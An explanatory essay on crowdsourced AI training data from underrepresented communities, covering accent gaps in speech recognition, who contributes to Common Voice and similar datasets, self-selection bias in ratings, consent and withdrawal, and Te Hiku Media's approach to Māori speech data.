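# Crowdsourced AI training data from underrepresented communities: who is sampled, on what terms, and how feedback shapes the model

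## What crowdsourced data is and what it means for it to be representative

Crowdsourced training data is the speech, text, images and judgements that AI developers gather from large numbers of people. Some contributors volunteer and some are paid. Others were editing an encyclopedia or chatting with a product, without thinking about training an AI system. The systems serve a much wider public than the one that supplied the data. An underrepresented community here is a group whose share of the data is well below its share of the people the model serves or affects.

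Speech recognition is a good place to see the consequences, because anyone with a correct transcript can count the errors. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, took a recogniser trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks and trained it further on 100 hours of recordings from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Those 100 hours covered five accents. The test covered the same five and nine more, which the designers of the benchmark had held back on purpose. Ten of the fourteen results, for the largest standard recogniser in the experiment, look like this:

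| Accent | Hours of Common Voice training | Test clips | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 2.7 | 132 | 3.9% |
| Australia | 7.0 | 414 | 5.5% |
| United States | 64.1 | 4,295 | 7.7% |
| England | 19.5 | 1,490 | 7.8% |
| Canada | 6.8 | 902 | 9.4% |
| Wales | 0 | 219 | 10.4% |
| New Zealand | 0 | 1,620 | 10.8% |
| India | 0 | 492 | 18.5% |
| Malaysia | 0 | 262 | 23.6% |
| Singapore | 0 | 477 | 24.2% |

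Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "turn the heating down before you leave" and the transcript reads "turn the eating down you leave now", it has one wrong word, one missing word and one added word. The person spoke seven words, so the rate is 3/7, or 43%. Every mistake counts equally, so missing the word "not" raises the rate by the same amount as missing "the". The recogniser made about one error for every four words spoken by the Singaporean speakers, and about one for every twenty-six spoken by the Scots.

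The table does not show that more hours of training data consistently mean fewer errors. Scottish speakers supplied the least training data of the five accents and got the best result. Welsh speakers supplied none and did nearly as well as Canadians. Resemblance probably explains part of this, since training on one accent can help a system recognise similar ones. The Scottish figure also rests on about ten minutes of test speech, so it could easily be off. Still, error rates average 6.9% for the five accents in the training data and 17.3% for the nine absent from it. The problem also extends beyond small research systems. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between standard and minority accents had narrowed by a statistically significant amount on only two of eight datasets.

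### Where the data comes from

Common Voice is a volunteer platform whose scripted recordings totaled 38,932 hours in 289 languages by December 2025, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 99,724 speakers in the English portion. Other volunteers listen to the clips and vote on whether the audio matches the text. Almost 93% of the English sentences come from a source that Mozilla labels "wiki", so a volunteer from Glasgow mostly reads encyclopedia prose aloud, which records her accent but not her own vocabulary.

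In paid crowdwork, the developer sets the task and pays people to do it, usually through an intermediary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hires workers through what it calls data work platforms. These workers choose between model responses, check the models for safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Open sites such as Wikipedia, discussion forums and code repositories are also crowdsourced, but their open calls were for things like encyclopedia articles or answers to other users' questions. AI developers later copied the results. The sources in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), reference works and community sites.

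User feedback comes from people using a released model, such as when they give a thumbs up, continue a chat or return for another visit. OpenAI may train its models on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may train on chats when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees to share them, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Most of these people use the model to get an answer or a working program, and contribute to training as a by-product.

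How easily a developer can add contributors from an underrepresented community depends on the data source. It can pay to recruit more raters from that community. It can also invite more volunteers, though they may not take part. With existing text, such as Wikipedia edits from 2012, it cannot change who contributed.

### How the data enters a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that a likely continuation such as "right" or "around" scores higher next time.

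During pretraining, each passage of text changes a model's weights slightly. OpenAI reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for GPT-6 Astra, as does Anthropic for Claude Opus 5. A token is a word or part of one. Writing from open sites matters most here, so a community that has published little online has very little effect on the weights.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. To address this, developers fine-tune it on requests and good answers written by people. The model learns to predict those answers in the same way it learned to predict text in pretraining, but from a far smaller and more carefully chosen set. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create material that resembles real office work. At this stage, a few hundred writers can determine how a model addresses millions of people.

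Preference tuning dispenses with the model answer. A rater sees two or more responses to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices as preference data. Often it then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any given response, and adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Other methods adjust the language model on the choices directly. Thumbs up and thumbs down from users fit naturally into this stage, though neither company specifies where in training it uses them. (OpenAI puts everything after pretraining under the one name "post-training".)

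A community can be well represented at one stage of training and missing from another. Its newspapers and novels may be in the pretraining text while none of its members are among the people who rate the model's answers. The model can then write the community's language fluently while its answers reflect what people outside the community prefer.

### Four meanings of "representative"

OpenAI describes the training text of GPT-6 Astra as having "substantial representation across EU official languages" but gives no figures. The phrase could mean that each language has its proportional share, that each is present, or that each has enough text for the model to use it well. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces this ambiguity back to the beginnings of survey sampling.

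In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-designed sample could stand in for a full count. He promised an "approximate miniature" of the population, which is still how most people think of a representative sample. If 30% of the population lives in the countryside, so does 30% of the sample. But no sample can match a population on every characteristic at once, as Chasalow and Levy point out, so someone has to decide which characteristics matter. With volunteers, it may be impossible to check even those, because many people don't report them. In the English Common Voice data, 78% of speakers did not state a gender, and the accent counts add up to about 23,200 of the 99,724 speakers.

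In 1934, Jerzy Neyman redefined "representative" to describe the method of sampling rather than the sample itself. On his account, the statistician needs to know each person's chance of selection. A survey can then deliberately include more people from a small group than its share of the population, and still produce a sound estimate for the whole population by giving each of them less weight.

Coverage is a weaker standard than a miniature. It requires only that every relevant group appear somewhere in the data. The Common Voice training set in the accent experiment did not meet this standard because it had no recordings of Singaporean speakers. Coverage does not specify how many recordings would be enough.

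A stricter standard requires enough data from each group for the model to work well for its members. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji, two researchers on bias in face recognition, who use "user-representative" for datasets in which every subgroup of users has an equal share. The proportions in such a dataset may be very different from those in the population. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a hate speech detector for use wherever people speak Portuguese. A random sample of posts in Portuguese would be overwhelmingly Brazilian. Yet one word that means a queue in Portugal is a slur in Brazil, and Angola and Mozambique have their own political vocabularies. The amount of text the detector needs from each country depends on how differently people there use the language, and population is a poor guide to that.

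In the oldest, political sense of the word, a representative is someone who speaks for others. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon took over the scheme. The reporters were valuable because they could judge their own and their neighbours' fields better than the average farmer. When their figures proved unreliable in the 1920s, the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and eventually it turned to random sampling. The numbers improved, but Chasalow and Levy stress that the department gave up its long relationships with the volunteers, and that farmers who had once helped describe their own trade became cases in a sample.

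All four senses depend on first deciding what and whom the data should represent, a question Bergman and colleagues raise. A dataset's target population is the group it should represent, and whoever defines that group can exclude people before any sampling starts. The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 bestseller *Middletown* partly because they wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results.

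### A group that is 1% of the population

When a group is small, a sample can be representative in one of the four senses but not in the others. If one person in a hundred in a country belongs to a minority, and a developer can afford 1,000 contributors, a proportional sample contains ten members of that minority.

Suppose the developer asks all 1,000 people whether a model's answer is acceptable, and opinion splits about evenly, both overall and among the ten minority members. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people asked. That is about 3 percentage points for the full sample and 31 for the ten, so the true share of the minority that finds the answer acceptable could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. To measure the minority's view as precisely as the country's, the developer would need to ask 1,000 of its members, which would require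 a proportional sample of 100,000 people.

Ten people are also a weak basis for training, because they cannot span a community's ages, regions and degrees of formality, and the model may pick up their individual habits. The Scottish result shows that there is no fixed threshold, since a group needs less data of its own the more its speech resembles the majority's. When a small group's speech differs more, its errors still barely affect the overall score. If the word error rate is 24% for a minority that makes up 1% of the test data and 7% for everyone else, the average is 7.17%. Halving the minority's errors lowers it only to 7.05%. Metzger and colleagues raise this objection to Meta's use of a single average over all of Common Voice to evaluate one of its recognisers.

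Those 1,000 people still have the same makeup as the country and include members of the minority, so the sample is representative by two of the four standards.

The developer could recruit 300 members of the minority and 700 other people. The margin of error for the minority would fall to about 6 points, but the sample would no longer be a miniature of the country. Neyman's weights correct the national estimate by counting each minority member as a thirtieth of a person and everyone else as 1.41 people. This loses some precision, so the national estimate is only as good as one from 714 people chosen at random. Training is harder to correct. If the developer applies the same weights there, the minority again has 1% of the influence on the model, though that influence comes from a wider range of voices. Without the weights, the minority has thirty times its proportional influence, which may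 be what a speech recogniser needs but is much harder to defend when the data are opinions about what a model should say. The developer also couldn't recruit 300 people from each of five such minorities, because that would take 1,500 places and the sample has only 1,000.

The developer might also ask the minority's association to name three people who know the community well. These three could catch mistakes that 300 recruits would miss. But no margin of error applies to them, and whether they speak for the other members depends on how the association chose them. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" can rarely be used without explanation, and a developer who uses it should state at least the intended sense and the target population.

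The kind of representation a developer ends up with depends on who contributes data, how the developer uses it, and how people respond to the resulting model. Contributors have to hear about a project, accept its terms, and do the work, paid or unpaid, and some groups drop out faster than others at each of these points. The developer trains a model on the data that remains, with its gaps and misleading material, and has to choose a rule for combining ratings when raters disagree. Once the model is released, users reward some of its responses and ignore others, and some users publish text it wrote. Developers can train the next model on both the reactions and the text, but they get very little of either from people who found the first model useless and stopped using it.

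## Who contributes and who is missing

Common Voice accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone and an internet connection, so its contributors show who responds to an open call. In the English data that Mozilla Common Voice released in March 2026, 18,513 speakers gave their gender as male and 5,531 as female, a ratio of more than three to one. Their ages are also uneven:

| Age | Speakers | Recordings | Recordings per speaker |
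|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 3,237 | 151,017 | 47 |
| Twenties | 11,493 | 639,952 | 56 |
| Thirties | 5,348 | 357,223 | 67 |
| Forties | 2,631 | 240,317 | 91 |
| Fifties | 1,584 | 133,561 | 84 |
| Sixty and over | 1,341 | 134,306 | 100 |
| Left blank | 76,628 | 918,028 | 12 |

Of the speakers who gave an age, 57% were under thirty and 5% were sixty or over. The older volunteers recorded more sentences each, so the gap between the age groups is slightly smaller in recordings than in speakers. People who left the age field blank make up about three quarters of the speakers but supplied 36% of the recordings, since most of them recorded very little. The age groups add up to slightly more than the 99,724 speakers in the release, probably because some people moved up an age band or filled in their profile between recordings.

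In Mozilla Common Voice's English dataset, 10,918 speakers reported a US accent, 3,419 an accent from England and 3,011 an Indian or other South Asian accent, although South Asia has far more English speakers than England. Another 429 reported a Southern African accent. Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya have no categories of their own, and a single US category covers all American accents, including African American English. Only 267 people reported a Scottish accent, but they recorded an average of 255 sentences each, nearly five times the American average. A newer release, from June 2026, added only 598 hours across all languages, too little to change these proportions much.

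Mozilla asks contributors for their age, sex and accent so that it can find gaps in who contributes and work with communities to fill them. Answering is optional, so Mozilla can measure these gaps only among people who give their details.

### Where people drop out

Survey researchers have long studied how respondents come to differ from the population being studied. Their total survey error framework distinguishes errors in the answers from errors in who gives them. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) applies this framework to the people who label training data. A coverage gap arises when the recruitment channel cannot reach some members of the target population. Sampling then determines which of the reachable people get an invitation. Self-selection bias arises because people choose whether to accept. For example, a survey about leisure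 will tend to attract people who have time to fill in surveys. AI data collection loses further contributions because developers reject some of the work and many contributors soon leave.

People are often left out of crowdsourced data because of the device they use. Many people in India and elsewhere go online only by phone. Newlands and Lutz (2020), in *Crowdwork and the Mobile Underclass*, surveyed 606 workers in India and the United States who used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. People with only a phone were practically absent in both countries. Among the Americans, those who relied more on smartphones also earned less. Many tasks display badly on a small screen, and experienced workers grab good tasks as soon as they appear by using software that runs on desktop computers. The survey covered only existing workers, so it cannot show how many others tried and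 gave up, and phones and task design have changed since 2020. Still, a developer who recruits on such a platform should not assume that everyone with internet access can take part. BI Norwegian Business School's *rich get richer also in the platform economy* (2020), a summary of the study, recommends subsidised data plans or shared workplaces in India, and tasks that work on a phone in the United States.

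Even people with the right equipment have to hear about the project. When Google collected recordings of English dialects from 120 speakers, it put up flyers around the company and invited employees to bring in friends and family. This is an easy way to recruit, but it reaches only people with a connection to Google. Mozilla Common Voice is open to anyone, but the amount of speech it collects in a language has little to do with how many people speak it. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists 1,905 hours of Esperanto, a language invented in the 1880s, in the project's 2024 data. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger, had 12 hours from 40 speakers. The March 2026 release has more Catalan than English. Esperanto and Catalan have devoted supporters who see recording as a way to help the language. The figures don't show whether Hausa speakers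 had not heard of the project, could not take part or did not want to.

### People who would rather not say

Some people hear the invitation and have good reason to decline it, or to take part without saying who they are. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, looked for transgender and non-binary speakers in six English-language datasets, all of which researchers use or could use to compare how well speech systems work for different groups. (Datasets seldom record sexual orientation, so the audit could cover only gender identity.) The share ranged from zero to 1.4%:

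| Dataset | Speakers | Transgender or non-binary |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | 0% |
| Casual Conversations V2 (Meta) | about 5,567 | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech (Meta) | 593 | 0% |
| Edinburgh accents | 122 | 0.82% |
| English Dialects (Google) | 120 | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | 0% |

The 0.82% in the Edinburgh data is one person. Meta's Fairspeech includes no non-binary people. Some took part, but Fairspeech left them out because there were too few recordings to give reliable results. This was reasonable for a single table of error rates, but it also means that nobody else can combine those recordings with others and learn from the larger set.

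Common Voice is the most surprising case because it is the largest and most open of the six. The English data from March 2026 does list 11 transgender and 17 non-binary speakers, who may have joined or updated their profiles after the audited release. They still make up only about one in 800 of the speakers who stated a gender. Sheppard and colleagues point out that openly identifying as queer risks discrimination and surveillance, and a voice is hard to anonymise. The form may also put people off. It offers "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary" as alternatives, so a transgender man has to choose between "male" and "transgender", although both are true.

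However, a low count does not prove that these voices are missing from the training data. Some of the 77,894 English speakers who left their gender blank are surely transgender or non-binary, and a recogniser can learn from their recordings even without gender labels. But without those labels, nobody can test how well the recogniser works for them. A share of 1.44% is also not necessarily too low relative to the population, since the Pew Research Center estimated in 2022 that 1.6% of US adults were transgender or non-binary. Sheppard and colleagues object to the size of the sample rather than its proportion, because so few speakers are not enough to measure differences in performance reliably.

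### Rejected work and short visits

Checking can remove contributors as well as bad recordings. *Neyshekar* (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Persian speech collection to which 198 people submitted 69,744 recordings. A checker rejected 10.7% of them for reasons that included hesitations, mispronounced words, background noise and informal forms where the text had formal ones. Eight of the 198 people ended up with no recordings in the dataset. These rules keep the training data clean, but they are harder to meet for people who stutter, read slowly or share a room with small children. They also leave room for judgement, since when four trained people checked the same 300 recordings, their agreement was 95.6% on acceptances but only 72.3% on rejections.

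Common Voice's volunteer checkers have rejected 12% of the English recordings and not yet settled another 15%. Listeners can easily mistake an unfamiliar accent for an error. In smaller languages, the greater problem may be a shortage of volunteers to check recordings. Pashto has more than 60 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and its recordings grew from 1.5 hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 in December 2025. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that volunteers had approved only 35% of those hours. The rest were not ready for ordinary supervised training.

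Checks on text ratings often assess the rater. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that researchers commonly choose workers for past accuracy, speed and how rarely they disagree with others. This catches people who click at random, but it also penalises people who disagree for good reason. For example, one Portuguese word means "queue" in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. If a rater from Portugal marks it as harmless and nine Brazilian raters disagree, her score falls and the platform may offer her less work, even though she is right about her own country.

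Most people who pass the checks record little audio. In the Persian part of Common Voice's June 2026 release, the typical contributor recorded eight clips, and 64% supplied less than a minute of speech. The most active contributor supplied nearly 23 hours, and 27 of the 4,338 contributors account for half of all the audio. Amirivojdan and colleagues measured this concentration by squaring each person's share of the hours, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If 100 people each supply 1%, the result is 100. For Persian it is 70, so the audio is as concentrated as if 70 people had contributed equally.

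Contributions to the Pashto data are also very uneven. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person does nearly everything, is 0.941. A group's share of the recordings can therefore be a poor guide to its share of the contributors. Women made 57.8% of the Pashto recordings, but a small number of very active women could have produced them. Recordings labelled as men's make up 0.3%, and nearly all the rest have no gender label. When Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 of the unlabelled clips, many sounded male to them. Speakers aged sixty and over made less than 0.1% of the recordings.

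Even the count of speakers is approximate. *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus* (Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues, 2025) notes that several people can record under one Common Voice identifier, as might happen when a family or classroom shares an account.

Many recordings from one speaker are useful up to a point, because a speech recogniser needs examples of many words, but the model can also learn that person's habits. In the Mozilla forum thread *Too many recordings?*, a member of the Turkish community recalls that one man with a heavy accent recorded so much that a model trained on the newer, larger release performed worse than the previous model. This evidence is anecdotal. The community responded by looking for more voices and changing how it divided the recordings between training and testing.

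### Why a bigger crowd can be just as wrong

It is natural to hope that these imbalances will even out as more people join. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 why they may not. For any average, such as the share of people who find a model's answer acceptable, he gave an exact formula for the difference between the contributors and the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer. To calculate ρ, one would give everyone in the population a 1 if they took part and a 0 if they did not, then correlate these numbers with their answers. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and as likely to be positive as negative. When people choose for themselves whether to take part, ρ can be consistently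 positive or consistently negative.

The contributors' average minus the population's average equals the covariance of the answers with the ones and zeros, divided by f. That covariance is ρσ√(f(1 − f)), where √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of the ones and zeros. Dividing by f gives the formula above.

Suppose 100,000 people in a country of 10 million rate a model's answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Opinion in the country is evenly split, so σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, which is too small to see on a graph, the error is 0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people is typically off by σ/√n, which is also 2.5 points when n is 400. The 100,000 ratings are therefore about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people, which is called their effective sample size. A developer who treated the ratings as a random sample would report a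 margin of error of 0.3 points, about one-eighth of the actual error.

A little self-selection is enough to produce this error. Of the 5 million people who find the answer acceptable, 52,500 (1.05%) take part, compared with 47,500 (0.95%) of the 5 million who do not. Recruiting more people reduces the error only if they differ from the earlier contributors. If the developer recruits another 100,000 people at the same two rates, 52.5% of all contributors will still find the answer acceptable, so the error will not shrink. (In the formula, ρ increases along with f, and the two changes cancel out.)

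The English speakers in Common Voice are a more extreme case. Among those who gave their gender as male or female, 77% are men. If about half of the world's English speakers are men, the error is 27 points, roughly what we would expect from a random sample of three or four people. The correlation between being male and contributing is only about 0.002, but it produces a large error because 24,000 people are a tiny fraction of an estimated 1.5 billion. Men may be more willing to state their gender, in which case the true imbalance is smaller. A speech recogniser also needs only enough men and women, not exact proportions. The formula matters most for ratings, where the average itself can become the training target.

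The best-known real example comes from the US vaccination campaign against Covid-19. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares two large surveys with official records of first doses. One survey invited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The other, run by the US Census Bureau, collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high. Both had tiny margins of error, and both had been reweighted to match the adult population on characteristics such as age and sex. By the paper's calculation, the 250,000 Facebook responses were no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. In a population of about 255 million adults, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between responding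 and being vaccinated is enough to reduce accuracy this much.

A third survey, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses a week but was much more accurate. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and provides a tablet and internet access to households that lack them. This is slow and expensive, which is one reason AI developers rarely do anything similar. Eckman and colleagues write that machine learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative samples.

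### Recruiting the people who are missing

With a quota, the developer decides in advance how many people it wants from each group and stops accepting people from a group once it has enough. This is easy on a paid platform that already has its workers' ages and sexes on record. PRISM, a 2024 collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people, used this method to match its British and American samples to the census. Quotas are much harder for a volunteer project, which would have to turn away willing men while it waited for women.

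Quotas correct a sample only for the characteristics they cover. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the population, with lower incomes, and those in the United States spend more time at home and alone. An age quota can bring in more people over sixty, but only those who do online piecework. The developer also cannot keep adding characteristics, because the groups become too small. Two sexes, six age bands, five regions and four levels of education make 240 combinations, or about four people for each in a sample of 1,000.

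Online surveys show how much error can remain uncorrected. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison in which several online samples missed 20 benchmark figures by an average of 6 to 8 points. Pew's own panel, recruited at random, missed by 7.8 points. Random recruitment does not guarantee accuracy, since people can refuse or drop out.

Everyone in a survey usually answers the same questions, but only about three raters label a typical item of training data. Even if a pool of 1,000 raters matches the population perfectly, the three who label a given item may all be young men from the same city.

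Targeted recruitment means seeking out a particular group, for example by advertising in its language or hiring in a particular region. Jahani and colleagues recommend it for Pashto data, where older speakers are almost entirely absent. It can fill one gap while leaving others. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes speech in Kenyan languages collected from 4,677 people, most of them from the counties where people speak those languages. It includes Somali, Maasai and Kikuyu, for which developers would otherwise find little data. But 64% of the contributors had been to college or university, in a country where most adults have not. Only about 5% were known to be over forty, though the true figure could be higher because age is missing for another 39.5%. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings will have been trained on much less speech from sixty-year-old farmers than from twenty-year-old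 students. Payment can draw in people who could not afford to volunteer, but they still have to find the project and be able to do the task.

Local organisations can reach people whom advertisements miss or who do not trust the developer. A language association or a village clinic can lend a phone, explain the task in person and help someone who reads with difficulty. Researchers from the queer community have done something similar on a small scale. One used word of mouth and social media to gather recordings from 14 people outside the usual gender categories, while the audit of Common Voice found none among nearly 95,000 speakers. Fourteen speakers are too few to train a recogniser or to measure its error rate with confidence. Recruiting through personal contacts also skews the sample, because people invite friends who resemble them and an organisation's staff tend to call on members they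 already know. It still misses people who have fallen out with the organisation or have never heard of it. Working with several organisations whose members differ makes such omissions less likely and lets the developer check whether each group's recruits speak or judge differently.

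## What contributors and their communities consent to

A clinic or language association that recruits speakers for a developer also has to explain what will happen to their recordings. The consent form normally covers the purpose of the collection, who else may reuse the data, whether the developer will publish it, and how a contributor can withdraw. Permission for one use doesn't imply permission for another. Casual Conversations V2 and Fairspeech, two of the datasets that Sheppard and colleagues audited for queer speakers, come from Meta, which lets other developers test speech recognisers on them but not train on them. Anyone can download the collection *A Palette of Transmasculine Voices*, but its makers intended it for voice coaching, and its terms allow neither training nor testing.

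Purpose is the hardest of the four to settle in advance. A speaker who read sentences aloud for a speech recogniser ten years ago could hardly have known that the same sentences might one day train a program to imitate her. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, warns speakers that they can never get a recorded voice back or control who uses it. (Te reo Māori is the Māori language.)

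The people who collect the data may not understand the terms either, and if they don't, they can't explain them well enough for contributors to give informed consent. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes how the legal scholar Chijioke Okorie asked workshop participants which licence they would choose for a dataset. Okorie found that many people in language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them.

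### What withdrawal can still achieve

If a contributor changes her mind, the developer can delete her recording from its own servers, which keeps it out of the next release and the next model. But if the developer published the dataset for anyone to download, it may not know who has copies, and it usually can't make those people delete them.

Every recording used in training adjusts the same weights, so a trained model normally contains no separate file of one person's data that the developer could delete. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her recordings. This is feasible for a small speech recogniser, but developers are unlikely to do it for one person when the model was trained on ten trillion tokens.

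Developers can prepare for contributors to withdraw their recordings. Suppose 1,000 people contribute. The developer splits them into twenty groups of fifty, trains a separate model on each group's recordings and combines the twenty models' predictions. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only her group's model, which is a twentieth of the work. But each model is trained on far fewer people's recordings, and this is likely to hurt speakers of rare accents most, because a group of fifty may include only one of them. Other methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the withdrawn recording. These take less computation, but it is difficult to prove that no trace of the recording remains.

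Even removing a contributor's data completely may change the model very little. If the 1,000 people supplied equal amounts and one of them leaves, the retrained model still uses 99.9% of the old data and will work almost exactly as before. Withdrawal can protect her privacy and end a voice clone built from her recordings alone, but it gives her almost no say over what the recogniser is used for. All 1,000 people could end the recogniser by withdrawing together.

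The law only partly helps contributors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. They can also demand erasure in many cases, and an organisation that has made their data public must then take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the request. Regulators decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data. They have more power over a developer that broke the rules. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company behind the photo app Ever to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

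Withdrawing data works best when the developer has never shared copies. The lead researcher of the 14-speaker queer speech collection meets every applicant to discuss their plans before releasing the recordings. This is slow, but the researcher at least knows whom to contact if a speaker withdraws.

### When the data belongs to a group

An elder who tells the story of her family's migration can consent to the use of her voice, but her cousins may have as much claim to the story. A photograph of a ceremony also involves the other people in it. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, an interviewee named Shedlock calls information about a Māori family or tribe "inherently collective", because many people hold it at any one time. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports the Māori technologist Amber Craig's view that Māori see such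 information as a living treasure to look after rather than own.

Individual consent also does not protect people who did not take part. If a few thousand speakers of a dialect let a developer record and label their voices, the model may then recognise that dialect in anyone's phone call. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, argues that individual data rights are of limited use against companies that can link data and draw conclusions about whole groups. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise a collective right to privacy.

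Community consent means permission from a group's own institutions as well as from each individual. The best-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, which the United Nations included in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. "Free" means that nobody pressures or manipulates the community. "Prior" means that the developer asks early enough for a refusal to stop the project. "Informed" means that the community knows what the project is for, who will profit, how long it will last and what could go wrong. The community decides through its own procedures, and it can refuse or set conditions. A company that collects material in a language from the web and contacts the speakers afterwards has not obtained prior consent, even if it offers them generous terms.

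The Declaration calls on states to seek this consent before, for example, passing laws that affect Indigenous peoples or approving projects on their land. It also recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. But it is not a treaty and does not specifically address training data, so it gives a community more of a moral argument than a legal one against an AI company.

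The CARE principles apply similar ideas directly to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019 as a complement to the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE stands for:

- collective benefit: the community should gain from the use of its data
- authority to control: the community decides how others collect and use the data
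- responsibility: those who work with the data must show how they support the community, for example by training its members
- ethics: the community's own values and wellbeing guide decisions from collection to later reuse

A speech dataset that anyone can find and download may satisfy the FAIR principles and still give its speakers no authority over it. The CARE principles do not specify which people or institutions should exercise that authority.

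### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a charity that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than thirty years ago to revive and promote the Māori language. Much of its caution comes from the language's history. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils who spoke Māori. After many Māori moved to the cities in the twentieth century, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

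Te Hiku had two decades of radio recordings, including one of the grandmother of Peter-Lucas Jones, its chief executive. Jones asked the local tribes for permission to digitise the recordings, and they agreed. He and the technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian, did not want to put the recordings on YouTube or Facebook, whose terms would have given those companies rights over them, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

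In 2016 Jones began interviewing native speakers in their nineties and wanted a transcript of each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. A speech recogniser could transcribe the interviews, but training one would normally require existing transcripts. Te Hiku instead started with written sentences and asked people to read them aloud, which learners could also do.

NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku staff first explained the project to elders, won their support and invited them to the station to read. A speech recogniser also needs recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language speakers, so Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the one that recorded the most. In ten days, about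 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. Te Mihinga Komene, a teacher who recorded 4,000 phrases, remembers the promise that Te Hiku would act as guardian while "you still own your audio".

The first recogniser, which Te Hiku built on an open-source model from Mozilla, was 86% accurate. A later one reached 92% on Māori and 82% on speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

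### Why Te Hiku declined open release

Shortly after the first version of Te Hiku's app came out, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Te Hiku regarded the request as theft. It also objected to publishing recordings openly. According to the licence for its Papa Reo language platform, most Indigenous people lack the money and computers to benefit from public goods, so open access would mostly help outsiders. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, compared placing data in Common Voice with the eighteenth-century practice of placing artefacts in museums.

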